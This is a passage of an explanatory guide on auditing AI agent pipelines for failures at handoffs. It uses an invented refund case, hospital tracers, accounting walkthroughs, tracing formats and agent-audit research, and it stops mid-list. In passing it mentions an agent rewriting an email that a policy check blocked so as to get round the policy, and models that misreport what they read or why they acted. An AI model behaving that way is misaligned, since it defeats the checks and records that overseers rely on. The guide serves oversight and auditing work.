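# Auditing multi-step AI agent pipelines for failures at handoffs between tools, models and humans

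## What it means to audit one agent task from end to end

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling software tools and acting on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process payments, and one model rarely does the whole job. A single request may pass through a model that reads it, a tool that looks up an order, a second model that writes a summary, a manager who approves a payment and a program that sends the money. Auditing a task from end to end means following it through every stage, from request to result, and checking what each stage received, what it passed on and whether its work met the conditions set for it. Auditors follow the whole task because information can be lost between two stages that both work correctly.

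### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

Definitions of an agent vary. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define one as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has specified. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much the system does between points of human involvement. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. At each step, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, puts the proposal through a check, carries it out and updates its memory. The check can be light for an action that only reads data, but may include a person's confirmation for one that is hard to reverse, such as a payment.

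Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, runs this loop. The harness assembles the model's input, executes the tool calls and keeps the records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters to an auditor because a model that never received a fact can produce the same output as one that ignored it.

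The pipeline is the chain of models, tools, stored records and people that a task passes through, and each part of it is a component. A handoff is a point where one component passes work, information or authority to another. A human checkpoint is a point where a person must review, approve or take over before the task can continue.

### An invented refund

An invented example illustrates these terms. A customer tells an online shop that an item arrived damaged and asks for a refund of 240 euros. The shop's policy requires proof of damage, and a manager must approve any refund above 200 euros. The task then runs as follows.

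1. An image tool examines the customer's message and reports that no photo is attached.
2. The agent calls the payment tool without an approval number, and the payment tool rejects the call.
3. A model writes a summary for the manager, which reads "damage reported".
4. The manager approves the refund.
5. The agent calls the payment tool again, this time with the approval number, and the tool pays 240 euros.

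The amount is right and the customer is content. But the shop has paid without the proof that its own policy demands, and the manager has no idea. The summary was even true, since the customer did report damage. It left out that nobody had seen any. (The item may well have been broken. An audit of this case would find that a condition went unmet, which is a different thing from finding that the customer cheated.)

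### Six kinds of handoff

The model hands work to a tool by writing a tool call, typically the tool's name and a set of arguments. A well-formed call can still be wrong, and hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* gives the cases where the user never approved the action or the system skipped a required check. The agent's first payment call was wrong in this way. It could have had the right customer and amount and still been unauthorized.

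The tool's reply then goes back to the model. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) traces failures at this boundary to missing evidence, missing control over an action's lifecycle or missing coordination with others who use the same resource. In one pattern it describes, the workflow continues without an effect it needed because the agent could not establish whether that effect had taken place. After a payment call timed out, for example, an agent would not know whether the payment had gone through. In the refund case, the image tool's reply was clear, and the loss came later.

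When one agent hands work to another, an auditor first needs to establish which agent is now in charge. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two arrangements. In one, a triage agent passes the conversation to a refund agent, which takes control of that branch of the work. In the other, a managing agent calls the specialist as a tool and remains responsible for the answer. The auditor also needs to establish what the second agent knows. In OpenAI's software for handoffs, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history by default, but a developer can set a filter that changes it. An auditor who does not know about the filter will misjudge what information the second agent had.

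When an agent hands over to a human at a checkpoint, the person depends on what the pipeline displays. Wang and colleagues describe a person's position by what he or she can know, see, stop and undo. The manager in the refund case could have stopped the payment but could not see the image tool's report.

Her approval then goes from human to agent, and it carries little information. She may have checked the proof, or only thought that 240 euros seemed reasonable, but the agent receives an approval number in both cases. Longer handovers have a related problem. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) defines handover as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task, and points out that knowledge of the task is usually split between system records and a worker's own account. The records are precise but cover only what someone set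 them up to capture. The worker's account includes intentions and plans that no log contains, but it is prone to omission and faulty memory.

The last kind of handoff is from one session to the next. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task exceeds that limit. In an engineering post on long-running agents, Anthropic contrasts two remedies. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation in place, and the same agent continues. A context reset clears everything and starts a fresh agent, which works from a structured note of the current state and the next steps. The reset succeeds only if the note contains enough for the new agent to continue the task. If the refund case had run overnight with a reset, the morning's agent would have had a record of the outstanding photo only if the note listed it.

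At any of these points, a condition can be passed on but stop restricting what the next agent does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic availability, where the information is still present, from operational preservation, where it still limits what the next agent may do. In the paper's example, a reviewer flags a missing security approval, the handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the executing agent acknowledges the gap but requests the send anyway. The paper breaks a binding condition into four parts: the instruction to stop, the prerequisite still unmet, the authority who can resolve it, and a permissible fallback. In the refund task, the phrase "damage reported" preserves none of these parts. A complete note would have read roughly "do not pay; proof of damage is missing; the customer must supply it; ask for a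 photo".

### Component tests, outcome tests and whole-pipeline audits

Component-level evaluation tests one component on its own, with inputs that the tester supplies. Every component in the refund case could pass.

| Component | Input in the test | Behaviour the tester wants | Behaviour in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tool | A message without an attachment | Report that there is no photo | The same |
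| Summary model | A customer's complaint of damage | A short statement that the complaint supports | "Damage reported" |
| Manager | "Damage reported", 240 euros | A decision that fits the summary | Approval |
| Payment tool | One call without an approval number, one with | Reject the first, pay the exact amount on the second | The same |

A better test of the summary model would require it to list every unmet policy condition, and the model would have failed that test. But to write it, somebody must already know that the manager relies on the summary to learn about the proof, which is a fact about the pipeline. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, call the general problem a decomposition mismatch. Classical testing relies on evidence about components and a bounded set of their interactions, while failures in agent systems often arise from the way the planner,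 memory, tools, users and other agents work together. How well component tests predict the behaviour of the whole system is an empirical question that the table cannot answer.

Outcome evaluation scores only the final result. It should check what actually happened, not the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of the agent's closing message. In the refund case, a simple outcome test passes because the right sum has reached the right customer. A stricter test that also checked for a photo on file would usefully fail the run, but it would not locate the fault. *A²E* (2026) notes that a failed score alone does not reveal whether the breakdown lay in reasoning, tool use, memory, the writing of the answer or the operation of the system. *AI Assurance* (2026) addresses the reverse case, in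 which the agent reaches a correct answer by an incorrect path, and classes it as a false positive and a risk in production.

Confusingly, many people call outcome evaluation "end-to-end" testing. *End-to-End LLM Evaluation*, from the documentation of the testing tool DeepEval, uses the term for treating the application as a black box and grading the result, and calls grading the path "trajectory-based". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) uses "end-to-end" for a test that exercises the complete flow through every layer of a system, including side effects. Microsoft divides its evaluators into "system" and "process" evaluation, but its "system" group includes a check that compares the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence. A report that a pipeline passed its end-to-end tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester examined.

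A whole-pipeline audit follows one task through every component and handoff, and checks the process as well as the result. The auditor works from the trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, results and approvals in one run. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in such a record, since an agent can go wrong early without raising any error. Grading an agent's trajectory is close to an audit and might catch the failure in the refund case, since one of Microsoft's process checks is whether the agent correctly used what its tools returned. But an audit also covers the manager's screen, the policy document and the payment ledger, none of which necessarily appears in the agent's own record.

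Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, set a strict standard for proving that a handoff was at fault. Their running example is a customer who receives credits from several service agents, each within the issuing agent's limit but together above the company's cap. To call this an interaction failure, an analyst must identify the boundary where the components met, establish how it introduced, amplified, authorised or preserved the violation, show that the rule no longer held at the end, and cite the recorded steps that connect these findings. If there is too little evidence to decide whether the rule held, the case stays unassessed. In the refund case, the boundary is the summary, the broken rule is that proof must come before payment, and the steps to cite are the image tool's report, the text shown to the manager and the ledger entry.

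An audit can inspect an agent's path by checking conditions that every legitimate route must satisfy, without requiring a fixed sequence of steps. Proof before payment is such a condition, but an audit need not require the agent to run the image tool before writing the summary, since other orders are also valid. This avoids most of the problem that Anthropic's engineers found with tests that demand particular tool calls in a particular order, which are too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers had not anticipated. The engineers advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. In one of their tests, a model found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written, though in their view it served the user better. Their advice is sound for measuring what a model can do, but the airline would presumably also want to know about the loophole.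 Anthropic also tells developers to read transcripts, partly because a failed grade may be the grader's mistake.

### Errors, omissions, interceptions and good practice

On the patient-safety site of AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, "error" covers both doing something wrong (commission) and failing to do what was needed (omission), provided that it puts a patient at risk. Agent auditors have a practical reason to list omissions separately and keep "error" for wrong acts. A wrong act usually leaves an entry in the record, like the payment call without an approval number. An omission leaves no entry, so the auditor can find it only by comparing the record with what the policy required. The refund case contains two omissions: the summary did not mention the missing photo, and nobody asked the customer for one.

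An interception occurs when a later step catches an earlier error before it reaches the final result. AHRQ's term "near miss" is broader because it also covers patients who escape harm through luck. *What are near-miss and good-catch events?* (2025), guidance from UTMB, a Texas university hospital, gives the example of a food tray delivered by mistake to a patient who must not eat. It calls the event a near miss if the patient points out the mistake, and a good catch if a technician notices and removes the tray before the patient starts eating. The patient is unharmed in both cases, but only the good catch is evidence that a check worked.

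Good practice is when a component does what the task required in a way worth keeping, whether or not anything had gone wrong earlier. In the refund case, the example is the payment tool's rejection of the first call. The rejection also intercepted the agent's premature attempt to pay, but nothing intercepted the missing photo.

An audit that recorded only the failure would direct the shop to the summary and nothing else. Someone might then rebuild the whole payment stage and remove the one control that had worked. *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple?* describes Safety-II, a school of safety thinking in which investigators should understand how work usually goes right so that they can explain why it occasionally goes wrong. Its founders mean it to complement the study of failures. An audit should also record interceptions because smaller failures, such as missed cues and lapses in communication,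 typically precede serious harm, as *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* explains for hospitals. If the payment tool rejects forty premature calls a day, the pipeline has a problem upstream, even if every final payment is correct.

Ma and colleagues separately record for each run whether an intermediate step broke down, whether a real violation followed, whether a later step stopped it, whether it reached the final decision or left the organisation, and whether the task was completed. For the missing photo, the answer to each is yes, except that no later step stopped the violation. An ordinary success rate would count only the task's completion.

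### Kinds of evidence

An invented case shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Mirto and colleagues give the same warning about the constructed cases in their own study. Real evidence on auditing whole tasks comes from several kinds of sources, each with a characteristic weakness.

Hospitals and financial auditors already follow single cases through an organisation. Their experience shows how the method works with people and documents, but it cannot establish that agents fail in the same places. Controlled experiments come closer to establishing where agents fail. A researcher who changes one handoff and holds everything else fixed can show that the change caused the loss, although the task is artificial. In experiments on whole workflows in test environments, errors can spread or be caught, but the people who build the environment decide which errors can occur.

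Other researchers start from runs that have already failed. In failure attribution, people read the traces and name the component and step responsible. Their labels are judgements, and two careful readers may disagree. Researchers can test a label with counterfactual replay, in which they restore the run to an earlier state, change one action and let it continue to see whether the result changes. One replay is weak evidence, because a model can behave differently on two identical attempts.

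Studies of human reviewers can show whether a checkpoint catches the failures it is meant to catch, at least for the reviewers and cases studied. Reports from deployed systems involve real customers and real money, but they have the poorest records. Wang and colleagues, who used two public databases of AI incidents, note that exchanges between the person and the system are among the least consistently recorded parts of an entry. If anyone had filed a report of the invented refund, it would probably have mentioned the 240 euros but not what the manager saw.

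## Following a single case in hospitals and financial audits

Hospital inspectors and financial auditors both examine organisations by following a single case from beginning to end. The method is called a tracer in hospitals and a walkthrough in accounting. Both professions deal with losses between departments, like the one in the refund case.

### The hospital tracer

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has used tracers in its inspections since 2004. Its surveyors pick a patient and follow that person's care through every department involved. According to the Joint Commission's *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet*, this lets them find problems in single steps and at the "interfaces between processes". Conventional inspections mostly examine one department at a time. *Patient Journey and Tracer Methodologies* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review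 written for Australia's national commission on healthcare safety, calls this approach vertical and the tracer horizontal. It describes vertical inspection as weak at finding disconnections between stages of a patient's care.

The Joint Commission's *How to Conduct a Mock Tracer*, a guide for hospitals rehearsing tracers, describes how a surveyor watches staff give care, reads the patient's record, and interviews staff, the patient and the family. A tracer usually takes 60 to 90 minutes but can take several hours, and tracers fill about 60% of an inspection. The guide advises surveyors to interview the person who performed the task, though a colleague who does the same job will do. Questions should be open-ended, and the surveyor should pause after each answer in case there is more. If something in certain high-risk areas needs a closer look, the surveyor can start a "second generation" tracer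 on that subject alone.

Surveyors prefer patients whose care touched many parts of the hospital, who moved between programmes or levels of care, or who were in high-risk areas. Following one such patient lets a surveyor examine many handoffs in a short time. But the surveyor cannot estimate from that patient how often handoffs fail across the hospital, because such complicated stays are not typical.

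An individual tracer follows one patient, while a system tracer examines a process that serves many, such as data management, and looks at how well departments coordinate and communicate within it. Surveyors still use patients as examples in a system tracer. For medication management, they might select someone with a complex set of prescriptions or someone who has had an adverse drug reaction. The boundary between the two types shifted in May 2024, when surveyors began assessing medication management and infection control during individual tracers instead of in a meeting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission tweaks hospital survey process*. Joint Commission staff told the trade magazine 24x7 that the accreditation model for 2026 keeps the same tracer method.

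The word "tracer" originally meant an illness. *The application of the tracer method with peer observation and formative feedback* (Steenbruggen, Maas and colleagues, 2021) dates the method to 1973, when Kessner and colleagues published it. A reviewer selected a few common illnesses with an agreed treatment and judged the whole practice by how its doctors handled them. Smith (1974), in *Application of the Tracer Technique in Studying Quality of Care*, tried this with high blood pressure at a family practice in Rochester, New York. He reviewed 45 patients' charts and judged the treatment satisfactory in 35. Six of the other ten patients had received no treatment, and four of those six had never come back after the diagnosis.

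Smith also found that charts contained a given item of the patient's history about 90% of the time when nurses were responsible for recording it, and about 55% of the time when doctors were. Smith could not tell whether the doctors had never asked about the missing items or had asked and not recorded the answers. Omissions cause this difficulty in any audit of records.

### The accounting walkthrough

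The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of internal control, the checks a company relies on to keep its financial statements correct, such as a second signature on large payments. It recommends walkthroughs as often the most effective way to understand how transactions flow and where they could go wrong. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the people there what they understand the procedure to require, and should also ask how other kinds of transactions are handled. The auditor uses the walkthrough and these answers to find where a necessary control is missing or badly designed.

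AS 2201 separates the design of a control from its operation. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if such people do operate it that way. A walkthrough that combines questions, observation and inspection of documents is ordinarily enough to judge design. It can also be enough to judge operation, depending on the risk and on what the auditor did during the walkthrough, but the auditor often needs more evidence. One payment processed correctly on one day is weak evidence about the rest of the year. Under the standard, an auditor gains more evidence by testing a control more extensively and over a longer period.

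In the refund case, suppose an auditor pulls 200 refunds of more than 200 euros and finds a manager's approval on every one. The approval step is operating as designed, but the design is flawed. The manager's screen doesn't show the image tool's report, so the shop is still paying without proof of damage. A single walkthrough would probably reveal this if the auditor asked the manager how she knew there was a photo. Now suppose the screen does show the report, but on busy Fridays the manager approves everything without reading it. The design is then sound but the step isn't operating properly, and an auditor who walked one refund through on a Tuesday would most likely find nothing wrong.

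The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to stop an error, regardless of whether one has occurred. Auditors must also consider weaknesses together, since several minor ones that affect the same account may add up to a serious one.

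### Mapping a process before it fails

Process mapping starts from a procedure rather than from a single case, as a tracer does. Staff set out the steps in order and look for places where care could go wrong. *First do no harm* (English, Ogola and colleagues, 2020) recommends that hospitals with few resources use both case analysis and process maps. One way to build a map is "walking the journey", in which someone follows the patient's normal route and interviews people along it.

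English and colleagues work through an invented drug error on a ward for newborns. On a busy Friday evening, the ward urgently asks the pharmacy for more gentamicin, an antibiotic. The ward's usual vials contain 20 milligrams, but some of the new ones are an adult preparation with 80 milligrams in the same volume, and the two look similar. One nurse collects the drugs, a second gives the first dose, and three more repeat the error over the following days. Nobody routinely checks what a vial contains, and the nurses' dilution chart covers only the 20-milligram kind. The process map shows six points where a check could have prevented or detected the error.

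They also describe coming across real wards where staff filled gaps in patients' vital-sign charts with invented normal readings, so as to hand the next shift a complete chart. The whole team knew, and nobody trusted a reading they had not taken themselves. An auditor who had only the charts would have wrongly concluded that the records were well kept.

Failure-mode and effects analysis adds scores to the map. A team lists the ways each step could fail, then rates each failure by factors such as severity, frequency and how easily staff would detect it. The team combines the ratings into a risk priority number and uses it to decide where to act first. Martins, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and mitigating the risks of patient harm*, applied the method to the handoff between the operating room and intensive care at a hospital in São Paulo. Managers selected 13 of the 185 staff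 involved in these handoffs. Over eight weeks, the 13 spent 32 hours in meetings, identified 12 possible failures with 36 causes, and proposed 23 preventive actions. The failures included incomplete information at shift changes and at points of contact between teams.

The participants reported that they could see the whole process, not only the part they worked in. That is useful, but Martins and colleagues evaluated the exercise through focus groups with the same staff and did not measure whether it reduced harm to patients. The method also depends on what the participants can imagine, whereas a tracer can reveal a failure that nobody thought to list.

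### How good the evidence is

Few researchers have tested whether tracers find more than ordinary inspections do. Hinchcliff and colleagues searched for studies of tracers in accreditation and found only three that qualified, one of which was a hospital's account of preparing for its first tracer inspection. Only one compared methods, a randomized trial that Greenfield, Hinchcliff and colleagues reported in *An empirical test of accreditation patient journey surveys*. In 2009, surveyors assessed 17 Australian healthcare organisations by following patients, alongside the normal accreditation survey. The two methods gave equivalent ratings on nearly three quarters of the criteria. Where the ratings differed, the tracer's was lower about 90% of the time. The methods also disagreed about which organisations should pass.

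The trial had no independent count of the real problems against which to check either method, so the lower ratings have more than one possible explanation. Some may reflect problems that the ordinary survey missed, and others may have been low because the patient's route never took the surveyor past evidence of good work. Greenfield and colleagues found tracers appropriate for mandatory clinical criteria and less effective for corporate and support functions. They had already left out criteria on the delegation of governance, which they believed a patient's journey would not reveal. They concluded that tracers complement the existing survey and cannot replace it.

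In practice, tracers often fall short of the description in the guide. Bouchard and Jean questioned 468 Canadian surveyors, in a study that Hinchcliff and colleagues summarise. The surveyors thought the method effective and credible, but complained that they had too little time to do it properly. So instead of checking clinical records, they relied largely on what staff told them, which is the kind of evidence the PCAOB ranks lowest. A hospital could therefore influence the result by preparing its staff.

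Steenbruggen and colleagues reviewed a different use of tracers, in which health professionals of equal status watch one another work and give feedback. Of 1,757 studies, they found eight that met their criteria, and all but one reported positive effects. They did not grade the quality of these studies, and they excluded accreditation. Most of the evidence comes from participants saying the exercise was valuable. Only one study covered the full range of outcomes, from people's reactions to changes in behaviour and results. The review provides decent evidence that clinicians accept the method, but only weak evidence that it makes care safer.

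*Using regulatory enforcement theory to explain compliance with quality and patient safety* (Weske, Boselie and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens after an audit. A large Dutch academic hospital had trained its own employees to work in pairs to audit wards, using an approach based on the Joint Commission's tracers. In early 2015, 64 auditors carried out 62 audits. The researchers observed 16 of these, chosen at random, read the resulting reports, and interviewed 23 auditors and 14 ward leaders. The auditors were supportive, explaining the rules and offering tips without making threats.

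About half of the ward leaders acted on the findings or intended to. The rest did not, and many had not even looked at the results. The main difference between the groups was whether the leader had believed in the rules before the audit began. Wards also could not fix some of the problems found, such as a shortage of storage space. The auditors differed slightly in strictness, so one might give incomplete compliance a red score where another gave it orange or green.

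This small study covers one hospital and relies on what ward leaders said they had done or meant to do. It has no comparison wards that went unaudited or had harsher auditors, so it cannot show that a tougher approach would have worked better. I'd put more weight on its simpler finding, that a clear report to the responsible person may change nothing. AS 2201, the source for accounting walkthroughs, is a professional rule and contains no data on how many faults they catch.

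### What carries over to agents

Applying these methods to agents rests on analogy. The way surveyors choose cases transfers easily. An auditor with little time should pick a task that crossed many handoffs or ended in a risky action, and should not quote a failure rate from it. Under AS 2201, auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. That seems wise for agents too, since a developer who knew which tasks the auditor would pick could tune the pipeline for them.

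Auditors of agent pipelines can also borrow the practices of examining interfaces closely and questioning the people at each human checkpoint. The manager in the refund case, for example, could say what she believed her approval meant. An auditor can also ask the summary model why it didn't mention the missing photo, but the reply is newly generated text based on whatever record the auditor supplies, so it is a weaker source than a nurse's memory of her shift.

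The Joint Commission's guide tells hospital teams to pass on positive findings and to leave staff names out of their reports, so that a tracer does not feel like punishment. The engineers and reviewers of an agent pipeline need the same feedback. The Dutch study suggests they also need a reason to care about the findings.

The analogy fails when a step is repeated, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. Under AS 2201, auditors can generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one if the company's general IT controls are effective. The payment tool in the refund case fits this expectation because it will reject every call without an approval number until somebody changes the code. The summary model is also software, but from the same complaint it might write "damage reported" on one run and "damage reported, no photo attached" on the next.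 A walkthrough of one run can reveal the design fault, but it takes many runs to find out how often the summary omits the photo. The auditor can have the model summarise the same complaint a hundred times in an afternoon, which a hospital surveyor could not do with a nurse.

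## The record an audit needs and how to follow a task through it

To have a model summarise the same complaint a hundred times, an auditor needs the complaint, the instructions and everything else the model received the first time. Many pipelines don't keep all of this, so before following a task, the auditor has to find out how the pipeline records its work and what is missing from the record.

### How tracing works

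Engineers use tracing to follow one request through many programs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share, and its introduction, *Traces*, explains the method. Each unit of work, such as a model call or a tool call, produces a record called a span, with a name, a start time, an end time and details such as an order number. The span also carries an identifier for the whole trace, one for itself and one for its parent, the span it belongs under. The root span covers the whole request and has no parent. Software can use the shared trace identifier to collect a run's spans from different machines, and the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree. In the refund case, the root span would cover the customer's request, and the image tool, the summary model and the two payment calls would each have a span beneath it.

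Each step has to pass the identifier to the next. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes how a program that calls another sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request, and how the receiving program uses them to start a new span in the same trace. If the work waits in a queue, a developer can record it as a second trace linked to the first.

A span also has a status, which by default means that the work finished without an error. The summary model's span would have this status because the model returned a summary as asked. The rejected payment call might well appear as an error, in which case an auditor who searched the refund trace for errors would find the one control that worked and miss the fault.

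OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which set common names for model calls, tool calls and agent runs, but a trace that follows them may still lack what an audit needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says tracing software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording a tool's arguments and results is also optional. From a default trace of the refund, an auditor could learn which model ran, how long it took and how much text it processed, but not that the model wrote "damage reported". For live systems that handle sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

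The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. The conventions had no official release there by 21 August, so two tools that both claim to follow them may record different things.

Some agent platforms record more from the start. OpenAI's platform traces new sessions by default, and its *Tracing* gives a real example in which an agent and two sub-agents worked for 97 seconds, producing a trace with 3 agent spans, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. An auditor still has to know the format, because for some tools the dashboard shows the reply in the call panel and leaves the result panel empty, which can make it look as though the tool returned nothing.

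### Where a trace breaks

A trace often stops at a company's boundary. OpenTelemetry advises companies to be wary of trace identifiers from outside, because attackers can forge them, and to consider withholding their own, because they can reveal how a system works. This is reasonable, but it splits the record. If the shop uses an outside payment company, the shop's trace contains the request and the reply, while the payment company has its own trace under another identifier. An auditor needs a shared reference, such as a payment number, to match the two.

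Compaction leaves a less visible gap in the trace, which may contain both the original conversation and the summary that replaced it but no entry for what the summary left out. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness log which identifiers and user constraints remain after each compaction, with a pointer to the full transcript. A program can check identifiers by matching text, but checking whether a reworded constraint still means the same thing takes another model call, which can be wrong.

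When a task goes to a human for approval, the trace typically contains the request, a wait and an answer. It doesn't show what the manager did in between, such as phoning the warehouse. Often the log doesn't contain the approval either. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and as a result the checker wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

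Shah and Kathrotia also measured how useful fuller records are. They built a harness that writes an entry whenever information moves between the agent's context, history, memory and the outside world, or from one agent to another. They then ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted a fault in half of them, such as a constraint lost in compaction or an approval used a second time.

| Record | Faults caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
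|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full records of each transfer | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the full record identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases. The same two people designed the record and chose the faults, so 98.3% is what a record can achieve when its designers know which failures to expect. The low scores for ordinary traces are more informative, because those traces contained nothing that could have revealed most of the faults. The extra entries were small, averaging 524 bytes, and most kinds took about 20 microseconds or less to write, but the stored text they point to needs additional space.

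### What to keep at each handoff

For every handoff, an auditor needs to know what the sender sent, what the receiver saw, what the receiver did, and on whose authority.

The log needs both the sent and the received version, because the harness may filter, shorten or rearrange a message on the way.

A record of authority should identify the approval, who gave it, what it covered and how many times the agent has used it. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that retry or resume after a crash and carry out a single approved action several times. In the refund case, such an agent would pay the 240 euros a second time under a genuine approval.

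The harness should record what the receiver did, because a model can misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness should also tie each tool's reply to the call that produced it. In the replay study, one planted line of text made a simple check of sources miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

A human checkpoint needs a fuller record. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which can show that somebody approved an action, from a decision trail, which also records the evidence available, the AI's summary or score, what the reviewer saw, what they accepted, edited or escalated, and who owned the decision. Its main example is hiring, where a recruiter may judge a candidate from a summary of an interview that software conducted. The safest way to preserve what a reviewer saw is to save a copy of the screen at the time of review, since the page may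 look different a month later.

The log should also include how long the screen was open. Nobody can read a ten-page file in three seconds, though a screen left open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it. Experiments are needed to measure how well people review what they do read.

### Five conditions for an auditable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions that a record must support before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

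- Action recoverability means that the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. A log entry for a database query without the query or the answer is not enough.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and delegation. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. With only the final email on file, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting round the policy.
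- Policy checkability means that the record has the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back through the tools and agents involved to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The weakest records have no protection. Stronger ones only allow additions, or give each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an entry breaks the chain. The strongest also carry a digital signature that an outsider can verify.

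For policy checkability, they allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, however much else the log contains. For example, if the shop's log left out the image tool's reports, an auditor could have millions of entries and still be unable to tell from them whether any refund had met the rule on proof.

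Omissions are still hard to identify because Nian and colleagues' measure of lifecycle coverage can't by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded, the same problem Smith had with his patients' charts in 1974. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and treat this as an open problem.

Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence that current systems fall short. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it. The scan did not measure how well the projects keep records. Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, which is plausible, but the scan did not test it. Several of the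 six are research projects, so the count doesn't describe the commercial pipelines an auditor is likely to meet.

There is better evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy, allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed entry. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model's response typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and it records who executed an action but not the whole chain of delegation behind it. In the refund case, it would have logged both payment calls but stopped the second only if somebody had written a rule that required proof.

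### Diagnosis with full and partial traces

Failures are much harder to diagnose when the record omits what each component received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems that includes every component's inputs as well as its outputs. Experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which the paper defines as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Chen and colleagues then asked language models to identify both, using either the full trace or only the outputs.

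| Method of diagnosis | Record | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the whole trace at once | Full | 62% | 28% |
| | Outputs only | 51% | 16% |
| An agent searches through the trace | Full | 66% | 30% |
| | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the last comparison as a 76% improvement in finding the step, a relative figure that corresponds to a gain of 13 percentage points. The inputs accounted for most of the gain. The searching agent found the right step in 19% of runs when only the inputs were removed, and in 23% when only the descriptions of the system and its configuration were removed.

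The diagnosing models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The advantage of full records over partial ones is likely to last longer than these scores, because even a better model can't read an input that nobody kept. Some failures were hard to locate even with full records. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, the diagnosis found the right step in 52% of cases when the failure came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

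Which component an auditor blames depends on how the decisive step is defined. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later component if its explicit job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. In the refund case, the manager would be at fault if checking the proof was part of her job, even though her screen never showed the image tool's report. An audit should therefore name the responsible component and state what information it had.

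### Following a task step by step

With an adequate record, an audit of one task can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the task. To look for faults, pick one with many handoffs or a risky action, as hospital surveyors do. To estimate how often something goes wrong, draw tasks at random. Write down which method you used.
2. Map the handoffs and list the conditions that the task had to meet. Work from the code, the settings and the written policy, before opening the trace. An auditor who starts from the trace will tend to check only the steps that are in it.
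3. Compare the two sides of each handoff. Put what the sender sent next to what the receiver saw, and check who had the authority to act.
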